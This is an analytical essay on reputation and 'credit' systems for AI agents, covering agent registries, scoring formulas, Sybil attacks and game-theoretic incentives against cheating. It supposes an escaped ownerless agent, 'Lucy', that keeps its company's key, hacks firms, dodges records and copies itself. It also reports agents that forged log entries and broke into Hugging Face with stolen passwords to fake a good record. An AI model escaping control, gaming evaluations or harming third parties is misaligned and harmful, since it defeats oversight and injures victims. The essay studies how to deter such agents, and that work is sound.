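When someone applies for a loan, the bank identifies them, checks their debt history and usually a score based on it, then decides whether to lend and at what rate. An AI credit system would need the same four layers: identity, record, score and consequence. Several projects already offer identities, records and scores for AI agents. Consequences are much less developed, and without them a bad record won't stop Lucy from renting another server.

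Lopez relies on the Agent Name Service (ANS) to trace agents that do have owners. Many details of his own approach come from RNWY, the reputation service he is building, and from his institute.

### Identifying an agent through its owner

ANS identifies an agent by a domain name that its operator controls, much as a website does. Suppose an airline's booking system receives a request from an agent that claims to work for a travel company. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, explains how the airline could check this:

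1. The travel company registers its agent in advance and proves that it controls its own domain, for instance by publishing a code there.
2. A registration authority issues certificates, which are digital documents that link the agent's name to a secret key.
3. The authority adds the registration to a log that anyone can read.
4. When the agent contacts the airline, the booking system looks up the registration, checks that nobody has revoked it, and makes the agent prove that it holds the key.

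The agent's name includes the version number of its software, so a new version needs a new registration. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an April draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), describes one certificate for the domain, which stays the same, and another for each version. A reputation service could therefore attach an agent's whole history to the domain and still detect when the operator changed the software.

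ANS should also reveal some changes of ownership. Jared Sine, chief strategy and legal officer of the domain seller GoDaddy, imagines a company that uses an AI agent to choose its suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, says ANS would let businesses detect this. Under the April draft, the authority would check who controls the domain at every renewal and every new version, and a monitoring service would watch the domain's ownership records. If the domain had changed hands, the authority would have to revoke the old registration. But if the supplier bought the whole company that ran the agent, the domain's registered owner might stay the same, and ANS might not reveal the sale.

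ANS proves less than its backers suggest. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) said ANS would show whom an agent represents, what permissions it has, and whether its code and history are unchanged. Rudra explains that ANS covers only who the agent is and leaves the receiving system to decide what the agent may do. A registration shows which version of the code the operator declared, but Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what the agent is actually running to future work.

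Registration may not even fully identify who is behind the agent. The basic registration in the April draft requires a domain but not a verified company name. An operator can choose to add a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a registered organisation. A fraudster could buy a domain that looks like a real supplier's and pass the check, because the fraudster does control that domain. An investigator could trace a basic ANS name to the domain and then to the company that sold it. That's a useful lead, but Lopez goes too far when he says we can trace an agent "back to the human who launched it".

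Registration is also voluntary. The airline could turn away every unregistered agent, but it would have to add that rule to its own system, and the rule wouldn't stop agents that break in with other people's passwords, as the Hugging Face agents did.

An ownerless agent might even be able to register itself, because the authority checks that the registrant controls a domain, not that the registrant is a person. Some domain sellers accept cryptocurrency, and Lucy has a wallet and an email account. Lucy would have to give the seller a false name or a real person's name, which would not be hard for an agent willing to lie. It would then have a valid ANS name without having an owner.

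GoDaddy has unusual influence over ANS for now. Its employees hold three of the five seats on the project's steering committee. The committee must hold an election within 12 months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. GoDaddy also sells the domain names that ANS depends on.

### Identifying an agent without an owner

ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, needs neither a domain name nor an identifiable owner. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, propose three registries, or public lists on the blockchain. QuickNode's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026) describes what each one holds:

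- The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to its name, description and services.
- The reputation registry collects ratings from wallets that have used the agent. Each rating consists of a number and a tag.
- The validation registry stores the results when an agent asks independent checkers to score its work.

A checker might, for example, repeat the agent's work with some of its own money at stake, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. The 8004 standard doesn't handle payments or set prices, and other services have to turn its data into scores.

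It attracted registrations quickly. RNWY's *Your AI Agent Is Either Property or a Participant. The Difference Matters* (2026) reports 13,000 registered agents on the first day, in January, and more than 30,000 within a week. RNWY's *ERC-8004* gives the first week's total as more than 24,000. Registering costs so little that either figure is almost no evidence of how many agents do any work.

RNWY's main objection to ERC-8004 is that its identity tokens can be transferred like digital art. Someone could spend three years building an agent's reputation and then sell the token. The buyer would inherit the agent's reviews, use them to commit fraud, and disappear.

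RNWY therefore adds a soulbound token to the agent's wallet. The name comes from the computer game World of Warcraft, in which players can't trade certain items after equipping them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed the idea for blockchain identity in 2022. If control of an agent passes to a different wallet, the token stays in the old one, and anyone who checks can see that the agent and its token are no longer together.

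But RNWY goes too far in claiming that reputation "can't be bought". An owner can't sell the token, but can sell the secret key to the wallet that holds it. The token stays in the same wallet, so the blockchain shows no change. This is risky for the buyer because the seller might keep a copy of the key and empty the wallet later. That risk would worry an honest buyer more than a fraudster who planned to use the wallet for only a week.

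The sale of an ordinary ERC-8004 token, by contrast, leaves a public trace. A careful customer could see when the agent was sold and ignore all earlier reviews. RNWY's design makes these open sales impossible and may make secret ones more attractive. The soulbound token still helps customers who don't check carefully, since they can't mistake a sold token for an original one.

RNWY is relevant to Lucy because any AI can create its own identity there with a key that only it controls. A person, a company's agent and an ownerless agent all register the same way, and RNWY's motto is "Same door, everyone". Lucy could therefore register, but her registration wouldn't show what a victim would most want to know, which is whether a wallet with two years of good reviews belongs to a company with insurance or to nobody.

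RNWY's token also identifies a wallet rather than the AI using it, so Lucy could switch to a different model and keep its reputation. It could also make ten copies of itself that all used the same key, and a stranger would see one agent with one history. ANS handles software changes somewhat better because it logs each version separately, but only if the operator reports the change.

RNWY mentions an academic proposal for a stricter token that would depend on an agent's hardware, software design and patterns of behaviour. The agent would put these tokens up as collateral and automatically lose them for misconduct. This would make it harder for an agent to lend its identity to another. It would also penalise an agent for moving to a new server or getting a better model, unless somebody decided which changes left it the same agent.

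### Who reports, and what counts

American credit bureaus get most of their information from lenders, who report how much someone borrowed and whether they paid on time. These facts are fairly easy to check. An AI agent's record would contain a much more unusual mix of information.

| | American credit report | ERC-8004 and RNWY | ANS with its planned scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Mostly lenders and debt collectors | Wallets that have used the agent or vouch for it, and the blockchain | The registration log, auditors and transaction records |
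| What it covers | Debts, late payments, bankruptcies | Ratings, vouches, age of the wallet, past transactions | Software versions, audits, completed payments, disputes |
| Who calculates the score | Scoring companies such as FICO | Any service that wants to | Competing scoring services |
| How long bad news lasts | Usually seven years | Indefinitely, on the blockchain | Indefinitely, in the log |
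| Who looks into a disputed entry | The bureau, which must normally do so within 30 days | Nobody named | Left to future work |

A wallet's age is hard to fake, and RNWY emphasizes this, saying that "time is ungameable". An older agent has had more time to misbehave and get caught. But a wallet can also sit unused for two years, so age should count for little without a record of what the agent did in that time.

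The more serious problem is that customers write the reviews. A customer can say whether Lucy delivered a blog post on time, but the company Lucy hacked that night wasn't a customer and couldn't leave a review. Hugging Face didn't hire OpenAI's agents, so it would have had no transaction to review. It also wouldn't have known which wallet to complain about, because the agents never identified themselves by a wallet.

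Lucy's host could often link an attack to a wallet, because the victim would know which server had attacked it and the host would know which wallet had paid for that server. A credit system aimed at harm to strangers would therefore need hosts to report misconduct as well as read about it. Neither ERC-8004's customer ratings nor RNWY's vouches were built around such reports, though a host could presumably post one as a rating.

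Somebody would then have to decide whether the report was true. A missed loan payment is usually documented, while an accusation of hacking may be mistaken or malicious, especially if it comes from a competitor. Under American law, people can dispute errors in their credit reports, and a lender that turns them down because of a report has to tell them so. An ownerless agent has no such rights. Its honest customers would also suffer if a false report got it thrown off its server in the middle of a job.

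### The score of agent 21470

Agent 21470, called RNWY Ambassador, shows how a record becomes a number. RNWY registered it on 28 February 2026 to introduce the service and answer messages. The score comes from QuickNode, which runs a website for browsing the ERC-8004 registries, and uses QuickNode's formula, not RNWY's. QuickNode's *RNWY Ambassador*, as it stood about two months later, gives these components:

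| Component | Mark out of 100 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 71 | 0.5882 | 41.76 |
| Sybil | 50 | 0.2353 | 11.77 |
| Reliability | 100 | 0.1765 | 17.65 |
| Total | | 1.0000 | 71.18 |

"Sybil" refers to a Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to fake a reputation or escape a bad one. Scaling up 50%, 20% and 15% so that they total 100% gives the odd-looking weights. The missing 15% was presumably for validation, which the page marks as "Coming Soon".

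The feedback mark of 71 comes from four ratings by two wallets. Three were 85 and one was 30, for an average of 71.25. One wallet gave three of the ratings, all on 11 April, first the 30 and then two 85s. All four are tagged "oracle-screening", so they were probably automated checks rather than customer opinions.

With so few ratings, each one has a large effect on the total. Without the 30, the total would be 79. One more rating, of zero, would bring it down to 63. The other two components contribute 29 points regardless of the ratings, so an agent with the same marks for those would score 29 even if all its ratings were zero.

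The most puzzling mark is for reliability, where the agent gets 100 out of 100 although the page labels it "Inactive" and has no data yet on how quickly it responds. QuickNode reasonably labels its confidence in the whole score "low", but a host that used only the number would miss that warning, as an automatic system quite likely would.

The agent's score of 71 doesn't yet correspond to a known risk of harm. FICO can test its scores against the outcomes of millions of real loans, so lenders have a good idea of how often people with a given score fall seriously behind on payments. To do the same for agents, somebody would have to follow a large number of them and count how many with a score around 71 went on to cause harm. Good customer ratings might turn out to predict very little about hacking. Still, the agent may be trustworthy, and QuickNode's formula might work well for an agent with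 thousands of ratings.

RNWY could give the same agent a quite different score, because it uses its own formula. ANS would also allow different scores, because under the April draft, competing services would collect the registration log and outside information about an agent, and each would publish its own score. MolTrust, a company that criticises this design, quotes a specification that compares such services to "two credit bureaus" scoring one borrower differently. A business would verify who had signed a score, but wouldn't recalculate it.

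MolTrust thinks people should be able to check the calculation. RNWY, which publishes its formula, would presumably agree. Open formulas make it much easier to spot errors such as a perfect reliability mark for an inactive agent. But a dishonest agent can also use them to learn exactly what to fake, which is one reason credit-scoring companies keep parts of their formulas secret. For a new, untested system, being able to find mistakes seems more important than making scores harder to fake.

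### Who would refuse a bad agent?

According to the AI Rights Institute, reputation would matter because hosts could refuse computing power to agents with bad records. RNWY lists exclusion from other dealings and higher insurance premiums as further penalties.

But the comparison with bank credit is weakest here. A bank checks an applicant's history because it is about to lend its own money, while a host that gets paid in advance isn't lending Lucy anything. If Lucy uses the server to rob somebody else, the host still keeps its fee, so it has little reason to turn Lucy away over a low score.

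Marketplaces have a better reason to check, since their customers will leave if agents cheat them. RNWY says it offers "transparency, not judgment" and lets people draw their own conclusions, but its own marketplace already uses trust scores to control access. An insurer has the best reason because it would have to pay for the damage. But it can't do much about an agent that doesn't have insurance unless hosts or marketplaces require coverage.

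The fight against spam suggests that hosts might cooperate without a law. To protect their users, many email providers reject messages from addresses on shared blocklists, such as those run by the Spamhaus Project. A host that tolerates spammers may have its other customers' email blocked too, which gives it a good reason to remove the spammers. Websites could put similar pressure on hosts by blocking traffic from any host that rented servers to known bad agents.

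An AI credit system wouldn't be a complete answer, because spam still exists and some hosts specialise in customers nobody else will take. But it might make computing power more expensive for a bad agent, and an agent that could barely pay for a server before might not survive the higher price.

Every host would also need a rule for agents with no record. If it refused them, even honest new agents could never build one. If it accepted them on the usual terms, an agent with a terrible record could abandon its wallet and return as a new agent. A deposit might be a reasonable compromise. A new agent would pay, say, three months' rent in advance and get most of it back if nobody had a valid complaint. People with no credit history can get a credit card in a similar way, by leaving money with the bank. Lucy could pay the deposit only if it had taken enough money with it when it escaped.

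### Dean Ball's version

Ball has proposed something close to an AI credit system, although he approaches it as a matter of enforcement. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that every agent should have a lasting identifier, like the Social Security number an American keeps for life. An agent that works for a person would have to be traceable to that person in many situations, so people would need identifiers too. Ownerless agents would have their own identifiers.

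The blacklist and asset freezes that Ball wants for criminal agents would mostly sort ownerless agents into those that may take part in the economy and those that may not. This is cruder than a score out of 100 but easier to apply, because a host wouldn't have to decide what score was good enough.

Ball's system would also need much more authority than RNWY's. Anyone can publish a score, but only someone with legal power, or control over a particular currency, can freeze an agent's money. RNWY's system could start with a few willing businesses, while Ball's would need nearly everyone to refuse the same agents, since a blacklisted agent needs only one host that will accept it.

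Ball suggests that an identifier could belong either to each running instance or to a model or family of models. Under the second option, crimes by some ownerless agents could get every ownerless agent running on the same model blacklisted. He calls this "a kind of collective punishment" and thinks the threshold would have to be much higher than one crime. He expects AI agents to do most AI research within a few years, and he likes that this option would give them a reason to make sure future versions of themselves behaved well.

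Identifying the model has a practical advantage over identifying the instance, because Lucy can get a new wallet in seconds, but switching to a different model would change how it reasons and perhaps its goals. But identifying the model can be unfair. If 10,000 ownerless agents used the same open-weight model and 100 of them committed crimes, blacklisting the model would also punish the 9,900 that had done nothing wrong. Those agents would also lose their incentive to behave well, since good conduct couldn't get them off the list.

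It's also hard to verify which model a stranger is running. Lucy could claim to use a model with a better reputation, or retrain its own until it no longer looked much like the original. Identifying instances is difficult too, because somebody has to decide whether a copy of Lucy inherits its bad record. The copy probably should, or else Lucy could escape any punishment by copying itself. But then the system needs a way to recognise copies that try to avoid detection.

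Ball would restrict even well-behaved ownerless agents. He would generally make it difficult for them to buy property or operate machinery, because he doesn't want them to be able to buy all the houses on his street and bulldoze them, for example. A credit score alone wouldn't prevent this, since an agent might have an excellent record until it did so.

He also worries about privacy more than Lopez's institute seems to. He would protect anonymous speech and let people prove they are human without revealing who they are, but he wouldn't allow anyone to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. This rule would help enforce the scheme, but it would also require people to give up some privacy so that hosts could recognise agents.

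### Lucy's credit history

Suppose Lucy starts out as a company's registered agent and then leaves for a rented server. The credit system would have to deal with it roughly as follows:

1. **Lucy leaves.** If it takes its secret key along, it can still pass for the company's agent. The company has to notice that it's gone and ask the registration authority to revoke its certificates. OpenAI needed days to realise what its agents had done, so Lucy might use the company's good name for some time.
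2. **Lucy gets a new identity.** It creates a wallet and adds a soulbound token. Anyone who looks it up sees a wallet that is one day old and has no reviews.
3. **Lucy looks for a host.** A cautious host refuses or asks for a deposit. A less cautious one takes the money, as hosts do now.
4. **Lucy finds work.** It writes blog posts for a few months, and its customers rate it. Its score rises, and it can move to a better host or take on larger jobs.
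5. **Lucy hacks a company.** It doesn't use its wallet or its real name. The victim traces the attack to the server and contacts the host, which looks up who paid.
6. **The host reports Lucy.** Someone has to check the accusation and attach it to Lucy's record. Other hosts then have to read the record and turn Lucy away.

Steps 2 and 4 are possible with existing registries. Step 3 depends on hosts choosing to ask for a record. Step 6, which would turn what would otherwise be a review site into a credit system, is the least developed part of the design.

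The table separates what Lopez argues in the op-ed from what he and his organisations propose elsewhere, and from what remains open.

| Feature | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An AI credit system for agents with no owner | The op-ed |
| ANS for agents that have owners | The op-ed, describing other people's work |
| An identity that stays with one wallet | RNWY |
| Public data and a published formula | RNWY |
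| Loss of computing power as the main threat | The AI Rights Institute |
| Higher insurance premiums | RNWY |
| Legal liability for "qualifying" AI systems | The AI Rights Institute |
| Who supervises the system | Open; RNWY wants its method to become a public standard |
| Who hears disputes | Open |
| Who has to consult the record | Open |

Ball also leaves open who should run such a system. He thinks the US government would probably fail if it took the lead, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. A startup or nonprofit that doesn't exist yet might do better, he thinks, with the government as a partner. A public blockchain makes supervision somewhat less important, because no single company can quietly alter an agent's history. Supervision is still needed, though, because whoever writes the most widely used formula decides what counts as a good agent.

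Sol and Caedris, the two readers who commented on the institute's statement of beliefs, worry about this and warn that reputation systems can become "coercive infrastructure" if the wrong people control them or if low scores lead to permanent exclusion. People are at risk as well as agents, because RNWY accepts both. Hosts and marketplaces could turn away a person who shared a wallet with a badly behaved agent, and that person would have nobody to appeal to.

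An appeals body would be useful even if nobody sympathized with the agent, because it would give hosts a reason to trust a bad report. Without that trust, they would have another excuse to keep taking Lucy's money. Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration to a future paper on governing ANS. Lopez's system needs it sooner, because an agent without an owner can't rely on an owner's lawyer to argue its case.

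## Would a credit record change how an ownerless agent behaves?

A credit record could probably restrain an agent that expects to operate for a long time and can't easily start again under a new name. But an agent can currently take a new name or fake a good reputation for a few cents.

### The incentive

Lopez's proposal relies on agents protecting their records to keep their access to computing power. The AI Rights Institute generalizes this, arguing that isolation sets back the goals of any self-interested system much more than cooperation does. It makes an exception for systems that nobody has offered a way to cooperate, which it expects to resist.

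A threat deters an agent only if the agent has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) likewise argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that legal penalties can't deter an AI that already expects humans to switch it off. So a credit system has to reward good records as well as punish bad ones.

The institute cites their paper as proof that any two parties will gain more from trading than from fighting once they have completed enough deals, but the paper supports a narrower claim.

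### Salib and Goldstein's game

They imagine AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have their own goals, and treat humans and AIs as two players. Each player can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

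Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The humans are in the same position, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose trade as a solution. Suppose an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power, and each side gains 3 if both keep the deal. Without a court, either side could get 5 by taking what it was promised and giving nothing back, so the trade is a smaller prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable contract reduces the payoff from cheating to 2. Both sides then keep the deal and can repeat it. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than an attack would bring.

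This calculation treats past earnings as something an agent loses by attacking, because in the model an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how much it had earned before. A war between humans and AIs might well destroy earlier gains, but an agent that robs a customer keeps the money already in its wallet, so it would compare the gain from the robbery only with what it could earn from future trade. An agent with 1,667 honest deals behind it therefore has no more reason to be honest than one with ten, unless its record earns it better terms that it would lose by cheating. A credit system could provide those terms.

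Future trade is also worth less than the same trade today, partly because the agent might not survive until then. Economists express this with a discount factor, d, the present value of a payment of 1 in the next period. An endless series of trades that pay 3 each is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if d is above this threshold. If d is 0.99, even an endless series is worth only 300, so adding rounds cannot bring the total to 5,000.

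This is less damaging than it looks. For an agent that trades once a day, a d of 0.9994 means valuing income a year away at about 80% of income today. An agent that trades every hour could be far less patient with the same d per trade. Salib and Goldstein also say their numbers are only illustrative. But their result does require an AI that cares about the long run and trading that has no known last round.

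Cooperation also requires each side to expect peace, because even with trade available, cooperating is best only if the other side cooperates too. If the other side attacks, attacking is still best. For example, if lifetime trade were worth 6,000, the AI should cooperate only if it thought there was at least a 50% chance that the humans would too. Lucy would similarly have to judge whether hosts would honour a good record or delete an ownerless agent anyway.

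The biggest difference from Lopez's proposal is that this game relies on courts, not reputations, to keep trades honest. Salib and Goldstein mention reputation-building in a footnote as a possible extra benefit. Following the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, they argue that reputation works well in small communities where the same people keep dealing with one another, but that a large economy of strangers needs formal law.

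As an example of what reputation might do without courts, they cite the economic historian Avner Greif's study of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who entrusted their goods to agents overseas. According to Greif, if an agent cheated one merchant, none of the others would hire him. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this and think the traders relied much more on courts. Even if Greif is right, the traders knew one another, and an agent who had cheated couldn't return under a new identity.

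### When cheating pays

Without a court, Lucy's own interest has to keep it honest. Suppose honest dealing brings Lucy c each month. Cheating, which could mean keeping a customer's money or robbing a company, brings g once. Lucy then abandons its name and earns v each month under a new one. Honesty pays when

c/(1 − d) ≥ g + dv/(1 − d)

The left side is the value of earning c every month from now on. The right side is the gain from cheating plus the value of earning v every month from next month on.

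With c = 10, g = 60 and d = 0.9, honesty is worth 100 to Lucy and cheating is worth 60 + 9v. If a bad record shut Lucy out completely, v would be 0 and cheating would be worth only 60. But if Lucy can start again under a new name, cheating is worth more than honesty once v exceeds about 4.4, which is less than half of what an established name earns. This threshold depends heavily on how patient Lucy is.

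| d | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Cheating wins when v exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 60 + 4v | Cheating always wins |
| 0.85 | 67 | 60 + 5.7v | 1.2 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 60 + 9v | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 60 + 19v | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 60 + 99v | 9.5 |

At d = 0.8, Lucy would cheat even if doing so meant it could never earn anything again. At d = 0.99, it would stay honest unless it could earn almost as much under a new name as under its old one.

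The chance of being shut down also lowers d. If hosts removed one in ten ownerless agents every month regardless of their records, d could not be higher than 0.9, even for a perfectly patient agent. Trying to shut down every ownerless agent would therefore give those that remain less reason to behave.

The calculation also assumes that somebody always records the cheating against the right name. Lucy stays honest as long as the chance of this is at least 56% if v is 0, or at least 93% if v is 4. The real chance could be much lower for a hack, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's accounts and left no wallet to record the hack against.

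### Cheap names

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), when people were beginning to trade with strangers online. They found that if anyone can change names for free, a community has to treat newcomers badly, because any newcomer might be a cheat with a new name.

In the worked example, if every new name earns nothing for eight months and the full 10 after that, cheating is worth about 99, just less than honesty. With a seven-month wait, it would be worth 103. But the eight-month wait also applies to honest newcomers, and it cuts the value of their whole future from 100 to 43. An agent that barely covers its costs would run out of money before the wait ended.

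A deposit would waste less, because an honest newcomer would eventually get its money back. If Lucy lost a deposit of slightly more than 50 whenever it cheated, it would earn more by staying honest, even if a new name could earn the full 10 at once. But this deposit is five months' earnings, and it would have to be larger if Lucy could steal more than 60.

Friedman and Resnick also suggested that a trusted body could issue each person a single name that they could never replace. Dean Ball's idea of a lasting identifier for every agent is similar. The issuer could check a person's passport, but it's much harder to say what it should check for software that can copy itself.

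An agent can also use many names at once. In the 2002 paper that gave the Sybil attack its name, John Douceur of Microsoft Research argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can't realistically stop one participant from posing as many. For instance, a system could make every identity solve a computing puzzle at the same moment, but a participant with ten times the usual computing power could pass as ten.

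Checking the age of a wallet, as RNWY does, wouldn't stop a patient agent. Lucy could create a hundred wallets today and have a hundred two-year-old wallets in two years. It might also buy an agent with a good history, as RNWY warns. A patient agent has the most reason to protect its record, but it is also the most likely to prepare spare ones, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Ratings on the live registries

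In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 under ERC-8004, the draft standard that RNWY builds on. They flagged reviewers whose behaviour looked coordinated, as if one party controlled many wallets, and then checked what remained after removing those reviewers' ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
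|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose reputation they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do it from another wallet. At these prices, a hundred fake ratings would cost $5.50 on Ethereum and 27 cents on Base. An attacker could ruin a rival's reputation just as cheaply.

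*AgentValve* (2026), which draws on this research, reports that more than 98% of the ratings included neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each chain, a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a pass mark of 90. The ratings also don't all measure the same thing, since one reviewer may rate how often an agent is online and another how often it succeeds.

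A newer count suggests that the ratings still come from few sources. At the start of December, ASPERN, a company that sells data about agents, showed that ten addresses had written 34% of 911,582 ratings. Of the 236,802 rated agents, 92% had only one rater. A service that automatically tests thousands of agents would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove fraud, but one rater's opinion is still very little evidence.

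In the worked example, these prices raise v almost to c. An agent that cheated could buy a reputation for its new name for less than the price of a coffee, so cheating would be profitable whenever it earned more than one month of honest work.

Lopez knows about this problem. The AI Rights Institute says it is working on RNWY partly to expose fake reviews, and that it has mapped dozens of possible attacks in an open-source project called Open Gravity. It also hopes somebody will find better solutions than RNWY. The institute could plausibly argue that today's ratings are poor because so little depends on them, but if hosts began to rely on the ratings, agents would also have more reason to fake them.

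*AgentValve* proposes a defence that limits how much a group of fake identities can gain. Honest agents decide how much trust to extend, and the group can't increase the total by adding members or vouching for itself. If honest agents had extended $50 of credit to Lucy's circle, a thousand fake wallets would still have only $50 between them. This protects the agents that extend the credit, but not a stranger whose computer Lucy hacks.

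### Cairn

Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory have built and tested a more careful rating system, called Cairn. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can look up a tool, a data source or another agent in Cairn before using it, and rate it afterwards.

Each rating is a score s between 0 and 1, with a weight w for how strong the evidence is. Cairn keeps two running totals, α for good evidence and β for bad. Both start at 1, and each rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. The average is α/(α + β). Cairn then pulls this average towards 0.5 when there is little evidence:

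score = C × average + (1 − C) × 0.5, where C = n/(n + 3)

Here n is the amount of evidence, and C is the confidence Cairn assigns to the average. One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458, so a single hostile rater can't do much damage. Evidence loses half its weight every three days. The table shows what happens to an agent that gets ten ratings at once and then none.

| Days since the ratings | Score after ten perfect ratings | Score after ten ratings of 0 |
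|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Fading makes sense for a data service that breaks and works again within days, but it would be much too forgiving for crime. After two quiet weeks, Lucy's record would look almost clean, so Lucy wouldn't even need a new name.

Chard and colleagues simulated several kinds of dishonest agent, averaging the results over 100 runs. Camouflaged agents, which gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones, are the most like Lucy. Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest when the researchers ran the simulation for longer. But the evidence against a caught agent faded, and other agents began to use it again, which gave it another chance to cheat before Cairn caught it again.

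Cairn also withstood groups that praised one another and agents that gave everyone else a 0, as long as the dishonest raters were a minority. As they approached half of all raters, the system failed suddenly, and the false 0s led it to classify nearly all the honest agents as untrustworthy. On all three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, flagged reviewers were already the majority. The comparison is rough, since a flagged reviewer may sometimes give a fair rating. But where new identities are easy to create, anyone can create enough of them to form a majority, and Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

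The result that should worry hosts most is that agents that always gave wrong answers became much harder to detect when other agents refused low-scoring partners. The researchers measured detection with F1, a score that is 1 when a system flags every liar and nobody else. It was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused any partner below a fixed score and confidence level, because the liars no longer got any work for others to rate.

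The liars can't have done much harm during this time, since they had so little work. But hosts that refused every low-scoring agent would also stop learning about those agents. An agent that had reformed, or that a rival had slandered, would have no way to show that it deserved a better score.

Chard and colleagues also had an AI model judge comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Its scores barely correlated with the agents' "karma", the site's measure of popularity. A credit system that relied on popularity could easily give good ratings to agents that are merely popular.

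### Agents that feared a record

The Hugging Face attack is perhaps the closest real case of agents expecting someone to judge them by a record. The prospect of the scorer reading their logs changed their behaviour, but they forged entries and carried out a break-in rather than stop cheating.

Lopez could fairly say that this is the institute's exception. Many of the tasks were impossible, so honesty would have earned those agents nothing. They also had no host to please, because their weights never left OpenAI's computers, as Ball points out in *on the loose*. The case therefore doesn't show that an agent with a real chance of honest work would behave as badly, only that an agent that needs a good record may try to fake one. On today's registries, faking a record is easier than doing months of honest work.

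The agents also had little reason to think beyond the test. Lopez writes that Lucy might "calculate" that reproducing is the best way to reach its goals, so he seems to have in mind an agent that plans ahead. An agent that only wanted to finish a task by Friday would have a d close to 0 for anything after Friday, and a record that followed it for years would not change its behavior.

### Crime, lax hosts and copies

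Even a patient agent has a financial reason to stay honest only if honest work pays more than theft. On the rough budget used earlier for a cheap model, Lucy earned $867 a month from blog posts and spent $730, leaving $137. With a monthly d of 0.9, a lifetime of this work is worth $1,370, so Lucy would gain more from a single theft above that amount, even if it never earned anything again. With a d of 0.99, Lucy would be much more patient and the theft would have to exceed $13,700, which is still a small sum for a cybercrime.

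A credit system could help by making honest work pay better. If a good record brought Lucy better jobs and cheaper servers, Lucy would have more to lose. This might deter crime better than an extra penalty, because Lucy can escape the penalty by changing its name but would lose the better terms.

Credit records wouldn't help much if even one host ignored them, since v depends on the best offer Lucy can get. But because Lucy's profits are thin, a small surcharge could deter some thefts. Suppose Lucy could steal $822, or six months' profit, with d still at 0.9. It would make more by staying honest as long as a new name earned less than $61 a month. A lenient host could ensure this by charging agents without a good record $76 more a month, about 10% on top of Lucy's costs. Hosts therefore don't all have to refuse bad agents to deter small thefts, though the same isn't true of large ones.

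Suppose ten copies of Lucy pursue the same goal and each earns 10 a month, as in the worked example. If they have separate records, each faces the same choice as before, and cheating pays once it can earn more than 4.4 under a new name. If they share a record, all ten lose their good name when one cheats, so cheating pays only if each can earn more than 9.4 under a new name.

That seems a strong argument for shared records, but the copies could respond by all cheating at once. The threshold then falls back to 4.4. A shared record could therefore replace occasional thefts with rarer, coordinated thefts that are harder to stop. If the copies have separate goals, a copy that wants to cheat has no reason to care what the others lose. Salib and Goldstein treat copies that share goals and coordinate as a single decision-maker, and warn that easy coordination among many copies could undo the incentives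 in their scheme.

### Exclusion

Sol and Caedris, the institute's two commenters, object to permanent exclusion on ethical grounds. It also creates a practical problem, because an agent that no host will ever accept again has nothing left to lose by misbehaving. Salib and Goldstein's AI ignores legal penalties for the same reason.

Permanent exclusion would also punish the wrong agents. A guilty agent can start again under a new name, so a ban can't make it much worse off than a newcomer. An honest agent with two years of good reviews has much more reason to keep its name. If a rival's slander got it banned, it would have to accept the ban or give up those reviews.

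RNWY offers the nearest reply, arguing that an open formula at least lets an agent's operator or another agent challenge errors. But an ownerless agent has no operator, and a host doesn't have to disregard an error just because someone has found it.

It would help if bad reports eventually stopped counting. A blockchain keeps them indefinitely, but a scoring formula could ignore old ones. In the worked example, eight months without income was enough to make cheating unprofitable, provided that an agent starting under a new name had to wait just as long. A permanent ban would add no further deterrence in that case, and a wrongly accused agent would regain its good standing in the ninth month if it could last that long without income.

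## Who would pay the victims if no owner can be found?

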